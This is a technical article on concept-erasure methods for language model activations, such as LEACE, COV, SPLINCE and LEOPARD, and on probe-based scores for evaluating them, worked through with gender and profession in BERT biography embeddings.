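COV and LEACE have the same interference only when measured with new probes trained on the edited activations. Both methods choose the directions to remove by the same rule, but COV changes the activations more. A language model's later layers are not retrained after the edit, and their weights suit the original activations. COV, also called spectral attribute removal, is the cruder method that damaged LLaMA's predictions more than LEACE did. Interference measured with new probes would not reveal this difference.

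LEACE's projection is oblique, so it can make a vector longer, which an orthogonal projection never does. When Belrose and colleagues erased a concept at every layer, the activations of some models grew until the computation failed. They fixed this by blending LEACE's matrix with COV's, using just enough of COV's to keep the total variance from growing. The blend still guards the concept, because any weighted average of two matrices that satisfy MC = 0 also satisfies it.

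### Erasing a concept while keeping a task

If gender and profession overlap, erasing gender also weakens the profession signal. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proposes SPLINCE, which prevents this for one chosen task. The edited activations must have zero covariance with the concept, as in LEACE, and keep their original covariance with the task label.

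In whitened coordinates, let a be the concept direction and b the task direction. LEACE sends a to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to a unchanged, so b loses its component along a. SPLINCE also sends a to zero, but it leaves b unchanged, along with everything perpendicular to both a and b.

The drawback is a larger edit than LEACE's, which is already the smallest possible. For a concept and a task with two values each, the geometry implies that the edit's average squared size is 1/(1 − r²) times that of LEACE, where r is the correlation between the best least-squares predictions of the concept and of the task from the activations. This size is a third larger at r = 0.5 and more than five times as large at r = 0.9. At r = 1 the two requirements contradict each other and the method has no solution.

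Retraining an unregularised linear classifier on the edited activations removes SPLINCE's advantage over LEACE. The two methods remove the same directions, so by the derivation above the retrained classifier can make the same predictions after either one. Holstege and colleagues prove this for any two projections that remove the same directions. SPLINCE can help when the classifier is frozen or regularised. Its effect in the middle of a network is less clear, because the layers above are non-linear and a covariance preserved at one layer may not be preserved at the output.

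In the biography experiment in *LEACE*, retraining the profession classifier after gender erasure raised its accuracy only from 77.3% to 78.1% but restored much of the gender bias. One measure of this bias is the gap, for a given profession, between the shares of women and men in it whom the classifier correctly identifies. The typical gap across professions was 0.198 before erasure, 0.084 after erasure and 0.158 after retraining.

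The same mathematics could make a concept subspace pure. Suppose the concept to erase is profession and the label to preserve is gender. The complement then keeps all of the activations' covariance with gender, so the part inside the profession subspace has none. A linear probe for gender trained on that part can do no better than a constant guess on the fitting data. Interference would be the same as for LEACE because the removed directions are the same, but retention might fall because the projection no longer measures activations along LDA's directions. Naowarat and colleagues did not test this combination.

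### When the task gives the concept away

Erasing gender from the data as a whole can leave it readable among people with the same profession. Suppose 80% of the women in a dataset are nurses and the rest are surgeons, with the proportions reversed for men. A score that averages 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons would average 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men, so it reveals gender. To hide gender, an eraser has to make these two averages equal. If it also keeps the one-point gap between nurses and surgeons within each gender, women must score on average 0.6 points lower than men in the same profession. Anyone who knows a person's profession can use this difference to help predict their gender.

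*Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that this conflict is unavoidable whenever a binary task and a binary concept are associated. An eraser that prevents linear classifiers from reading the concept across the whole dataset must either destroy the linear task signal or leave the concept linearly readable within at least one task group. SPLINCE is designed to keep the task signal, so in these cases it leaves the concept readable within a group.

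The alternative in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* is task-conditional LEACE, which removes the average difference between women and men within each profession but keeps whatever can be inferred about gender from the profession itself. With two task groups and a two-valued concept, it deletes at most two directions.

He and colleagues tested task-conditional LEACE on 19,237 chest radiographs. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for it. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. After ordinary LEACE, tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Without that check, the erasure would have looked successful, because an attacker who saw only the image vectors did worse at detecting tubes than someone who knew only the diagnosis. The task-conditional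 version recovered most of the linear task performance lost under ordinary LEACE, and its leakage within diagnosis groups stayed within a preset margin of ordinary LEACE's. Its ordinary leakage score will look poor whenever task and concept are associated, because the method is designed to preserve that association.

### Non-linear erasure

A non-linear probe can recover a concept even when the class averages are equal. If women's activations lie at −1 and +1 along some direction and men's lie at −2 and +2, both groups average 0, but a probe can separate them perfectly by their distance from 0.

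Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, try to make the whole distributions match. Their method, LEOPARD, uses gradient descent to learn an orthogonal projection that minimises the maximum mean discrepancy. Here the similarity of two vectors x and y is exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. The squared discrepancy is the average similarity between pairs of women, plus the average between pairs of men, minus twice the average between a woman and a man. With unlimited data, it is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

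The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. LEOPARD alone does not remove strong linear signals well, so it works better after an orthogonal version of LEACE has removed them.

The method is much more destructive than linear erasure. On BERT's biography vectors, a non-linear probe predicted gender with 99.4% accuracy before erasure. When LEACE and LEOPARD together kept 150 of the 768 dimensions, gender accuracy fell to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% baseline, but profession accuracy also fell, from 80.0% to 65.5%. Keeping only 50 dimensions reduced both to 54.1%. Two earlier methods that use a neural network as the eraser reduced profession accuracy to 55.6% and 51.4%, and left gender slightly easier to predict.

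Some of this loss is unavoidable. If the edited activations are independent of gender, any profession predicted from them is also independent of gender, so the predictions cannot be fully accurate when most nurses in the data are women and most surgeons are men.

Purity is also hard to apply to non-linear erasure. Keeping 150 dimensions means deleting 618, and it would be misleading to call all 618 "the gender subspace". In BERT, a probe can predict profession with 53.4% accuracy from 28 random dimensions, so a subspace more than 20 times as large is almost certain to be impure. If the eraser is a neural network, there is no concept subspace, so retention and purity are undefined.

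An eraser that works against one non-linear probe may not work against another. According to *LEACE*, erasers built for one kernel (a function that measures similarity, like the one above) have not generalised well to others. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that erasing a concept against non-linear probes in general, without causing damage, is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, activations could hold a concept in an encrypted form that no practical probe would detect.

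### Which estimator for which purpose

LEACE is the best default for studying what a concept subspace contains. LDA gives the same retention and purity, but its leakage is high, so another subspace might represent the concept equally well. MLR retains slightly more profession information than LEACE in BERT (77.7% against 76.0%), but it has the same problem, with 63.8% leakage, and its purity is only 13.5%. It is more useful for checking how much retention is possible.

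COV does as well as LEACE for erasing a concept before training a new, unregularised linear classifier. COV is also simpler, because it needs only the class averages. LEACE and LDA need the inverse of a covariance matrix, which does not exist when there are fewer examples than dimensions and is unreliable when there are only slightly more. Software can substitute a pseudo-inverse, but LEACE and LDA may then no longer match.

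If the edited activations go back into a frozen network, LEACE is preferable to COV because its edit is smaller. SPLINCE is worth trying when the activations go to a frozen linear classifier for a single known task, provided that the task and concept are not too strongly correlated. Task-conditional LEACE suits data that will be shared with people who may already know the task label. LEOPARD is appropriate when a non-linear probe must fail to recover the concept and a large loss of other information is acceptable.

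Unlike these methods, distributed alignment search uses the model's own output to find the subspace, so it is an option for models that generate text but not for BERT or HuBERT.

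## Splitting the data and training the probes

The same projection can earn different scores depending on how a researcher divides the data and trains the probes. A full test has seven steps:

1. Choose a target concept and another concept, and count how often each pair of their labels occurs together.
2. Train a probe for each concept on the full activations. If either one barely beats its majority baseline, choose a different concept, layer or model.
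3. Split the labelled activations into three sets that share no examples, called space-train, probe-train and test.
4. Estimate the projection P on space-train.
5. On probe-train, train the four probes for retention, leakage, purity and interference, and an ambient probe for each concept to supply the bounds. Score all six on the test set.
6. Put random subspaces of the same size through the same test.
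7. Repeat with new random splits and report the spread.

### Three sets and two kinds of generalisation

The three-way split comes from Naowarat and colleagues. Earlier erasure studies often found the subspace and trained the probes on the same examples, and this overlap makes LEACE's leakage optimal by construction.

Using three sets lets a researcher distinguish two kinds of failure. The probe may fail to generalise from probe-train to test, or the subspace may fail to generalise from space-train to the other two sets. A probe that does much better on probe-train than on test has overfitted. To check the subspace, the researcher can re-estimate it on probe-train and see whether the scores improve. When Naowarat and colleagues did this for speakers, the scores became nearly optimal, which suggested that the original subspace had not generalised well.

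The results also depend on whether the new data contain new examples of known classes or new classes. In the HuBERT experiments, all three sets had the same 39 phone classes, but space-train had 40 speakers and the other two sets had 40 different ones. Probe-train contained 70% of each new speaker's frames, and the test set contained the remaining 30%. Those two sets have to share speakers because a probe cannot identify a speaker it was never trained on. The speaker scores therefore depend on whether directions that separate one group of voices also separate another. Naowarat and colleagues expect the same difficulty for faces and languages, where any sample contains only some of the possible classes.

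Neighbouring frames of speech are often nearly identical, so it is safer to keep each recording in one set than to scatter its frames across sets. Repeated runs should also change the split, because a linear probe with an ordinary penalty on large weights has one best solution for given data, and changing only its starting weights tests very little. On 1,000 independent test examples, an error rate of 20% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. Frames from the same speaker are not independent, so the standard error is larger for the same number of frames.

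Data from another source are a harder test for a probe. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), the performance of probes trained to predict language learners' proficiency fell by 37.9% on texts from outside the training distribution. The probes had apparently learned the texts' language and topic in addition to the writers' skill.

### When one label predicts the other

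When profession and gender labels are correlated, even a flawless profession subspace reveals gender to some extent. An invented dataset of 1,000 people shows how much this matters:

| Profession | Women | Men | Mistakes if one guesses the more common gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 360 | 40 | 40 |
| Surgeon | 80 | 320 | 80 |
| Teacher | 120 | 80 | 80 |
| Total | 560 | 440 | 200 |

Suppose a subspace identifies everyone's profession and contains nothing else. A gender probe can still guess "woman" for nurses and teachers and "man" for surgeons, and be wrong about only 200 people. Purity is therefore 20%, while the best case, set by the majority baseline, is 44%. If the ambient error is 1%, this flawless subspace has a rescaled purity of only (20 − 1) / (44 − 1), or 0.44.

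In general, let p(y, y′) be the share of examples with target label y and other label y′. If the subspace retains the target perfectly, then

purity ≤ 1 − Σ_y max_y′ p(y, y′)

When retention is imperfect, the ceiling rises by at most the share of target labels that the retention probe gets wrong. LEACE's retention for profession in BERT is 76%, so the ceiling could rise by up to 24 percentage points, which makes it a loose bound.

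The ceiling is exact for a probe that can compute any function of its input, but a linear probe can miss it. Suppose the subspace is a line, with nurses at −1, surgeons at 0 and teachers at +1. A linear probe can tell the three professions apart, but a linear gender probe has only one threshold on the line, so it cannot separate surgeons from both nurses and teachers. The most accurate one labels nurses as women and everyone else as men, which gives 240 mistakes and a purity of 24%.

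Interference also has a lower bound. If the complement contains no information about profession, a gender probe trained on it must classify the same share of people as women in every profession. The best share in this dataset is 60%, which matches the share of women among teachers but misclassifies at least 30% of nurses and 40% of surgeons, for an overall error of at least 28%. The error can be somewhat lower with linear erasure, because it removes only the linear information about profession.

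Kumar and colleagues saw the effect of correlated labels when they trained a network to judge whether one sentence contradicts another while removing information about negation words, which are common in contradictions. As they strengthened the correlation between negation and contradiction in the data, a negation probe's accuracy after removal rose rather than falling to 50%. They point out that the main-task features alone would predict negation that well. Such a score therefore doesn't establish whether removal worked.

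Leakage has the same problem. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) imagine a language in which "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Deleting the direction that encodes number leaves the direction that encodes the choice of verb, and number can still be predicted perfectly from the verb. Reaching zero leakage would require deleting the verb direction too.

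### Correcting for correlated labels

One remedy is to discard examples until the labels are independent. In the invented dataset, the largest subset with independent labels and the same overall proportions of professions and genders has 227 people: 91 nurses, 91 surgeons and 45 teachers, with 56% women in each group. Profession no longer predicts gender, so the ceiling returns to 44%. This remedy discards more than three quarters of the data because there are only 40 male nurses.

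Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, did this for two grammatical concepts in BERT: whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and whether a different noun just before the verb is singular or plural, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys". In their test data, the noun before the verb was singular in 86% of cases after a singular subject and 71% after a plural one. They trained the probes that judge an edit on a subset without this correlation, but left it in the data used to make the edit, because people who edit real models cannot always remove it. A purity test can likewise balance probe-train and test but leave space-train as it is. Balancing space-train as well would show whether the correlation had spoiled the estimate of the subspace.

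Shuffling labels provides a control that keeps all the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses it for probes that predict which hidden states from a language model's written reasoning will work when patched into the model. Early states worked more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the paper shuffles the labels among states at the same position and retrains the probe. The real probes beat the shuffled-label probes in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUC in one model and 0.263 in another. AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and 0.5 is chance.

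For purity, one would shuffle the gender labels among people with the same profession, in both probe-train and test. The shuffled labels keep each profession's gender proportions but are otherwise random, so the error of a gender probe retrained on them estimates the ceiling for that subspace and type of probe (24% in the example of the line). If the error on the true labels is clearly lower, the subspace reveals gender beyond what profession implies.

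Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues build the correction into their impurity score. For k concepts with two values each, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Split the labelled test data 80/20. On the larger part, train a small neural network to predict concept j from the representation of concept i.
2. Put the network's AUC on the smaller part in row i, column j of a table.
3. Make a second table in the same way, but predict concept j from the true labels of concept i.
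4. Subtract one table from the other, square the entries, add them up and take the square root. Multiply by 2/k to put the result between 0 and 1.

Suppose two evenly split concepts have labels that agree 80% of the time, so the AUC for predicting one label from the other is 0.8. If each representation predicts its own concept perfectly and the other with an AUC of 0.8, the tables match and the impurity is 0. If one representation predicts the other concept perfectly, one entry differs by 0.2 and the impurity is 0.2. Squaring the differences removes their sign, so a representation that contains too little information also counts as impure. The tables show the direction of each difference, which the total does not.

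Their second score measures information about a concept that is spread over several representations. They set aside representations whose correlation with the concept exceeds a cutoff and compute the AUC using the rest. They repeat this with cutoffs from 0 to 1 and average over cutoffs and concepts. A score near 0.5 means that the remaining representations contain no information about the concepts.

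To test both scores, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues generated 3,000 examples with five correlated concepts and represented each concept by a number near 0 or 1. In an impure version, the exact value of each number also encoded the other four concepts. The first score rose from 4.7% in the pure version to 22.6% in the impure one, and the second rose from 66.3% to 72.4%. The mutual information gap, a common older measure, was 99.93% for both versions. The small networks could detect the extra information in the impure version, but a linear probe would probably miss most of it.

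Guerner and colleagues instead change the distribution by combining the part inside the subspace from one text with the complement from another, which makes the two parts independent. They use the language model's own next-word probabilities to measure the information in each part. Their four criteria correspond closely to retention, leakage, purity and interference, although they use "containment" for what Naowarat and colleagues call purity. The method needs a model that predicts the next word, so it does not apply to HuBERT.

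### When a probe uses the wrong features

Kumar and colleagues prove that a gender probe can use profession features even when gender features suffice. This matters most when the probe's weights define the subspace, as in MLR or INLP, because weights that partly reflect profession then become part of the subspace. It matters less for a probe that only measures purity, because purity is whether gender can be read from the subspace, regardless of which features the probe uses.

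They also suggest detecting the problem by training a clean gender probe on people who all have the same profession, so that it cannot rely on profession. The method then compares the two probes on the people who break the pattern, here the male nurses and female surgeons. The spuriousness score is |1 − a/a*|, where a is the accuracy of the probe under test on these people and a* is that of the clean probe. If a is 54% and a* is 90%, the score is 0.4.

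Canby and colleagues accept the warning about correlated training data, so they balance the data used to train the probes that judge an edit. They reject the wider conclusion that probe-based edits are unreliable. They argue that the evidence came from linear methods that delete a concept, and might not hold for methods that replace one value with another. Guerner and colleagues attribute the problem to the measure, because the correct subspace gets the best score once the two parts are independent. LEACE and COV avoid the specific problem in the proof because they use class averages instead of a trained boundary. Correlated labels still affect them, because the average activation for nurses shifts towards the average for women.

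Recent experiments suggest that probes often learn the wrong features. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a probe to detect horses from an image network's activations and collected images without horses that it misclassified as horses. They then trained a second probe using those images as its "horse" examples. Across 148 concepts, probes trained this way detected the real concept with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for chance. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), most earlier truth probes had an AUC between 0.86 and 0.94 on an ordinary test. When the test separated truth from compliance, nearly all of them did worse than chance.

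*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trains probes only on selected directions that should carry over to new data. This restriction makes sense for a deployed detector, but a purity probe should be trained on the whole subspace, or it may miss the information it is meant to find.

### Choosing and checking the probe

A badly trained probe makes too many mistakes. These mistakes lower retention and raise interference, so the subspace looks worse than it is. They also lower leakage and raise purity, which makes the subspace look better than it is. High purity is therefore convincing only if the probe had a good chance of finding the other concept.

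Tuning each probe separately on a held-out part of probe-train helps. Canby and colleagues, for example, tried four learning rates for their linear probes and kept the version with the best validation accuracy. Rescaling the inputs also helps, because a penalty on large weights makes it hard for a probe to use directions with little variance. An L1 penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero, is a poor choice for estimating a subspace. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites earlier work showing that an L1 penalty selects arbitrarily among correlated features, so the result is not unique.

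Non-linear probes can detect information that linear ones miss, so they make tests of purity and leakage stricter but tests of retention and interference easier to pass. The bounds need to come from the same type of probe. The choice of type often makes little difference. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) compares the two types at predicting a language model's success from its activations, and they mostly perform alike. The exception is GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, at its highest reasoning setting, where a small neural network reached an AUC of 0.76 and a linear probe reached 0.64.

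To measure how much a flexible probe memorises, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between real and control accuracy selectivity, a word that other researchers use for an edit's effect on other concepts. Their results for ELMo, an older language model, were:

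| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Smaller hidden layers, penalties on large weights and fewer training examples could all improve selectivity with little loss of accuracy, at least for part-of-speech tags. Early stopping did not help, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, usually didn't either.

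*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes, but *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they are unlike language. They give a word the same tag in every sentence, whereas "love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its method learned the random tags with 74.5% accuracy and so looked unselective, although other tests had found the opposite. A representation that encodes which word it stands for already contains much of the information the control task needs. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the shortest code for the labels given the activations instead of accuracy, which avoids tuning the probe for selectivity.

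Random labels for individual biographies cannot carry over to a test set, because biographies do not repeat as words do. A control for biographies has to rely on something that does repeat, so gender can be shuffled within professions. Another control runs the same inputs through a network with the same architecture but random weights. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), this comparison eliminates some false discoveries from probing and makes the remaining effects much smaller. *Excess Separability* (2026) adds a comparison with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences in the text, which for gender would include pronouns.

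### Controlling for size, class count and rare classes

Larger subspaces tend to contain more information about every concept. In BERT, random subspaces with one vector per profession had an average purity of 4.6% against gender, close to the worst case of 0.9%. A profession subspace with a purity of 5% might be impure only because of its size. If random lines are as pure as the gender line, the gender line's purity is not evidence that it is unusually well separated from other concepts.

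Varying the number of dimensions and plotting retention against purity is also useful, since a single size may favor one estimator. Researchers who then pick the best size should do so without looking at the test set. To compare gender and profession using subspaces of equal size, they can merge the professions into two groups, such as medical and other, which reduces the LEACE subspace for profession to one dimension.

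Rare classes shrink the range of the scores. If 95% of people have the same value of the other concept, the majority error is 5%, and purity cannot meaningfully exceed that. A test set with equal numbers of each class widens the range, but rare examples must then be given more weight in training, or the probe will predict the common class too often and inflate purity. Balancing the training data by discarding common examples may be wasteful. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes for spam and dishonesty with one to ten positive examples. For the best probes, adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples raised the AUC by about 0.05 on average, compared with using equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

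### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Retention clearly exceeds ambient accuracy | The ambient probe has overfitted or stopped training too early | Retune it, or add training data |
| Leakage is minimal on space-train but not on new data | The estimated class averages are inaccurate | Add examples to space-train |
| Retention is good for known classes and poor for new ones | The subspace fits the particular classes in space-train | Add classes, then dimensions |
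| Purity is high but retention is low | The subspace represents very little | Compare with random subspaces |
| Purity matches the error on labels shuffled within classes | The labels are correlated | Balance probe-train and test |
| Purity is well below that error | The subspace contains extra information about the other concept | Try another estimator, or balance space-train |
| Purity is high with a linear probe and low with a neural network | The other concept is present in non-linear form | Run a control task to rule out memorisation |
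| Purity falls steadily as dimensions are added | Larger subspaces contain more of everything | Compare with random subspaces at each size |
| The best and worst cases nearly coincide | One class dominates, or the model represents the concept poorly | Check class counts and ambient accuracy |
| Scores vary widely between splits | There are too few test examples, speakers or rare-class members | Add data and report the spread |

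## Reading the scores: gender and profession in BERT

Naowarat and colleagues ran the full test on gender and profession in BERT. None of the subspaces they found does well on all four scores for both concepts, and some of the best-looking scores mean very little.

### The biographies

The biographies come from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), a study of gender bias in automated recruiting. De-Arteaga and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, as in "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". They kept the 28 most frequent occupations, which left 397,340 biographies. The profession label comes from the opening sentence, and a classifier has to infer it from the rest of the text. The gender label comes from pronouns, so it has only two values, which De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge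 leaves some people out.

Naowarat and colleagues represent each biography by one BERT activation, the CLS vector, which belongs to the special marker at the start of the input. They use the dataset's three standard parts for three different jobs:

| Part | Biographies in the original release | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 258,370 | Estimate the subspace |
| Development | 39,635 | Train the probes |
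| Test | 99,335 | Score the probes |

With a test set this large, an error rate of 26.6% has a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points, so gaps of a tenth of a point in the results are noise. Gaps of several points are too large to be noise, although a different training sample could also shift the scores a little.

Probes predict both concepts from the full activations well enough for the test to make sense. But the profession probe's accuracy is 74.7%, lower than the 79.3% that *LEACE* reports on the same kind of vectors. This is probably because Naowarat and colleagues trained their probes on the development set, which is less than a sixth the size of the training set. If so, 74.7% understates the best case for retention, and it is not surprising that some profession subspaces exceed it.

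### The gender subspace

All scores are percentages.

| Gender subspace | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 53.5 | 99.1 | 25.3 | 70.0 |
| Random | 60.3 | 99.1 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| MLR | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| LDA | 99.3 | 99.0 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| CPCA | 99.2 | 58.2 | 68.3 | 30.5 |
| COV | 99.1 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
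| Best case | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |

All five estimators pass on retention, but they split into two groups on leakage. After the MLR subspace is deleted, a new probe still identifies gender 98.7% of the time, so the deletion has hidden almost no gender information. Deleting the LEACE subspace lowers the probe's accuracy to 58.6%, still five points above the baseline because the test uses unseen biographies.

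Purity and interference look excellent for nearly every row, including the random one. The purity score could hardly have been bad, because of how the professions are distributed. *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi, 2019) lists the number of women and men in each profession. (The column headings appear to be swapped, because as printed they would make nine out of ten nurses men. Once corrected, the counts give 46.1% women, the same share as in LabHC's *Bias in Bios*, a hosted copy of the dataset.) Professor is the most common profession among both women and men. The best guess is therefore "professor" whether or not the person's gender is known, so knowing it doesn't make the guess more accurate.

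Yet gender carries information about profession. About 9% of the women are nurses, compared with less than 1% of the men. An error rate doesn't reflect this difference because "nurse" never becomes the best guess. A score based on the probe's probabilities, such as log loss, would.

Interference is more informative here. Deleting the LEACE subspace raises profession error from 25.3% to 26.5%. *LEACE* found an increase of the same size with a different data split. Erasing gender from these vectors evidently removes little profession information.

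### The profession subspace

The last two columns report purity and interference on the 0-to-1 scale introduced earlier, where 0 matches a probe on the full activations and 1 matches the majority baseline.

| Profession subspace | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference | Rescaled purity | Rescaled interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 30.0 | 74.7 | 0.9 | 46.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Random | 53.4 | 74.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
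| MLR | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| LDA | 76.0 | 63.0 | 26.6 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| CPCA | 72.2 | 29.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| COV | 72.0 | 30.0 | 0.8 | 15.2 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Best case | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

Retention is again high for all five estimators, and well above the random subspace's 53.4%. Leakage again separates MLR and LDA from the rest.

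LEACE may leave traces of profession even though its leakage of 30.0% equals the majority baseline, which looks better than its result for gender. Accuracy can miss weak leakage when one class is much larger than the others. Professors outnumber physicians, the next largest group, by almost three to one, so faint evidence that someone is a physician won't change the probe's answer from "professor". Women and men are closer to equal in number, so faint evidence about gender changes many more answers.

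Purity varies most between methods. A gender probe inside the CPCA or COV subspace has an error rate of only 0.8%, so gender can be predicted as well from these two profession subspaces as from the whole activation. Both methods use the differences between class averages directly, and these include gender when most nurses are women. LDA and LEACE allow for correlations within the activations, which raises the error to 26.6%, only a little over halfway to the best case.

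Deleting the LEACE subspace raises gender error from 0.9% to 15.1%. Deleting the MLR subspace doesn't raise it, but this doesn't count in MLR's favour, because a probe can still identify profession with 63.8% accuracy afterwards. MLR's two disentanglement scores together imply that the gender information in its subspace is also available outside it, since a probe inside the subspace identifies gender 86.5% of the time, yet deleting the subspace leaves gender as readable as before.

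LEACE's gender subspace, rescaled in the same way, scores 1.00 for purity and 0.03 for interference, compared with 0.56 and 0.31 for its profession subspace. The profession subspace's larger size explains part of this difference, and the choice of score also contributes. Knowing someone's profession often changes the best guess about their gender, but knowing their gender never changes the best guess about their profession. The purity score can therefore reflect the association between the two labels in only one of the two tests.

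### How much of the impurity comes from the labels

Correlated labels limit how pure any profession subspace can be, and Prost and colleagues' counts let us calculate that limit for the biographies. Guessing that every nurse is a woman is wrong for 1,738 of 19,001 nurses, while guessing that every professor is a man is wrong for 53,438 of 118,487 professors. Guessing the more common gender in each of the 28 professions is wrong for 148,465 of 397,907 people, or 37.3%. *TaCo* (Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues, 2023) reports a matching accuracy of at least 62% for predicting gender from occupation alone.

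A subspace that identifies every profession can therefore have a purity of at most 37.3%, rather than the majority error of 46.5%. LEACE's purity of 26.6% is 19.9 points below the majority error, and the profession labels can account for at most 9.2 of those points. At least 10.7 points must come from information that the labels don't contain. LEACE's subspace doesn't identify every profession, so its ceiling could be higher and the labels' share even smaller. Relative to the 37.3% ceiling, its rescaled purity is 0.71 instead of 0.56.

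The extra information may be finer detail about people's work rather than about gender itself. De-Arteaga and colleagues merged professors of every subject into one class. If the activations for nursing professors are shifted towards those for nurses, the subspace will give a probe information about their gender that the label "professor" does not. We would need a dataset with finer labels to distinguish this from a separate trace of gender.

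The lower bound described earlier, for a complement with no information about profession, is 11.0% on the same counts, with the probe guessing "woman" for 45.1% of the people in every profession. About 10 of the 14.2 points of damage that LEACE does to gender would therefore be unavoidable for any method that hid profession completely. LEACE hides only what a linear probe can read, so the unavoidable part may be smaller for LEACE, but much of the damage probably comes from the dataset and not from a poor choice of subspace.

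Besides profession and pronouns, the biographies contain many subtler clues to gender. Jourdan and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, to predict gender from the biographies. It reached 99% accuracy on the original text and 90% after they replaced first names and explicitly gendered words. Profession alone would have given it about 62%.

### After fine-tuning

Naowarat and colleagues repeated the test on a BERT model that had been further trained (fine-tuned) to predict profession. The model comes from *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced RLACE. The scores are averages over five copies trained with different random seeds.

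| Gender subspace after fine-tuning | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 53.5 | 96.1 | 15.9 | 70.0 |
| Random | 55.3 | 96.1 | 62.3 | 15.9 |
| MLR | 96.9 | 92.7 | 69.9 | 15.9 |
| COV | 72.9 | 67.8 | 54.1 | 15.9 |
| LEACE | 95.9 | 68.5 | 70.1 | 15.9 |
| Best case | 96.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 15.9 |

| Profession subspace after fine-tuning | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
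|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 30.0 | 84.1 | 3.9 | 46.5 |
| Random | 84.1 | 84.2 | 18.2 | 4.1 |
| MLR | 84.7 | 84.1 | 12.9 | 4.5 |
| COV | 84.5 | 37.9 | 11.1 | 15.0 |
| LEACE | 84.4 | 38.0 | 36.9 | 13.8 |
| Best case | 84.1 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 3.9 |

After fine-tuning, 28 random directions retain all of the profession information. Fine-tuning may have pushed the professions so far apart that almost any 28 directions pick up the differences. High retention therefore no longer shows that an estimator has found better directions than random ones. Deleting MLR's profession subspace has no effect on profession accuracy.

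Naowarat and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning made profession more salient and suppressed gender. The first claim is well supported, but the second is true only in a relative sense. Gender stands out less, but a probe on the full activations still identifies it 96.1% of the time, down from 99.1%. COV's gender line runs between the average vector for women and the average vector for men. A probe using only this line now identifies gender just 72.9% of the time, but a probe can also use it to pick the right profession 45.9% of the time. The gap between the two averages presumably now consists mostly of differences between the jobs women and men hold.

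They also write that the purity of the profession subspace rose for every estimator, but in their results MLR's fell slightly, from 13.5% to 12.9%. LEACE's rose from 26.6% to 36.9%, or from 0.56 to 0.77 after rescaling. The 36.9% is close to the 37.3% that the labels alone would produce, so the correlation between the labels may explain nearly all the gender information in LEACE's profession subspace in the fine-tuned model. In the original model, it explained less than half of the shortfall in purity.

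LEACE's leakage rose from 58.6% to 68.5% for gender and from 30.0% to 38.0% for profession. Naowarat and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have made the representation more redundant. Testing the eraser only on its own training data would have shown no leakage in either model.

Ravfogel and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to hide gender during fine-tuning. They trained BERT to defeat an adversary, a classifier trained at the same time to predict gender. By the end, the adversary did little better than chance, but a new linear probe trained on the finished model identified gender with more than 99% accuracy.

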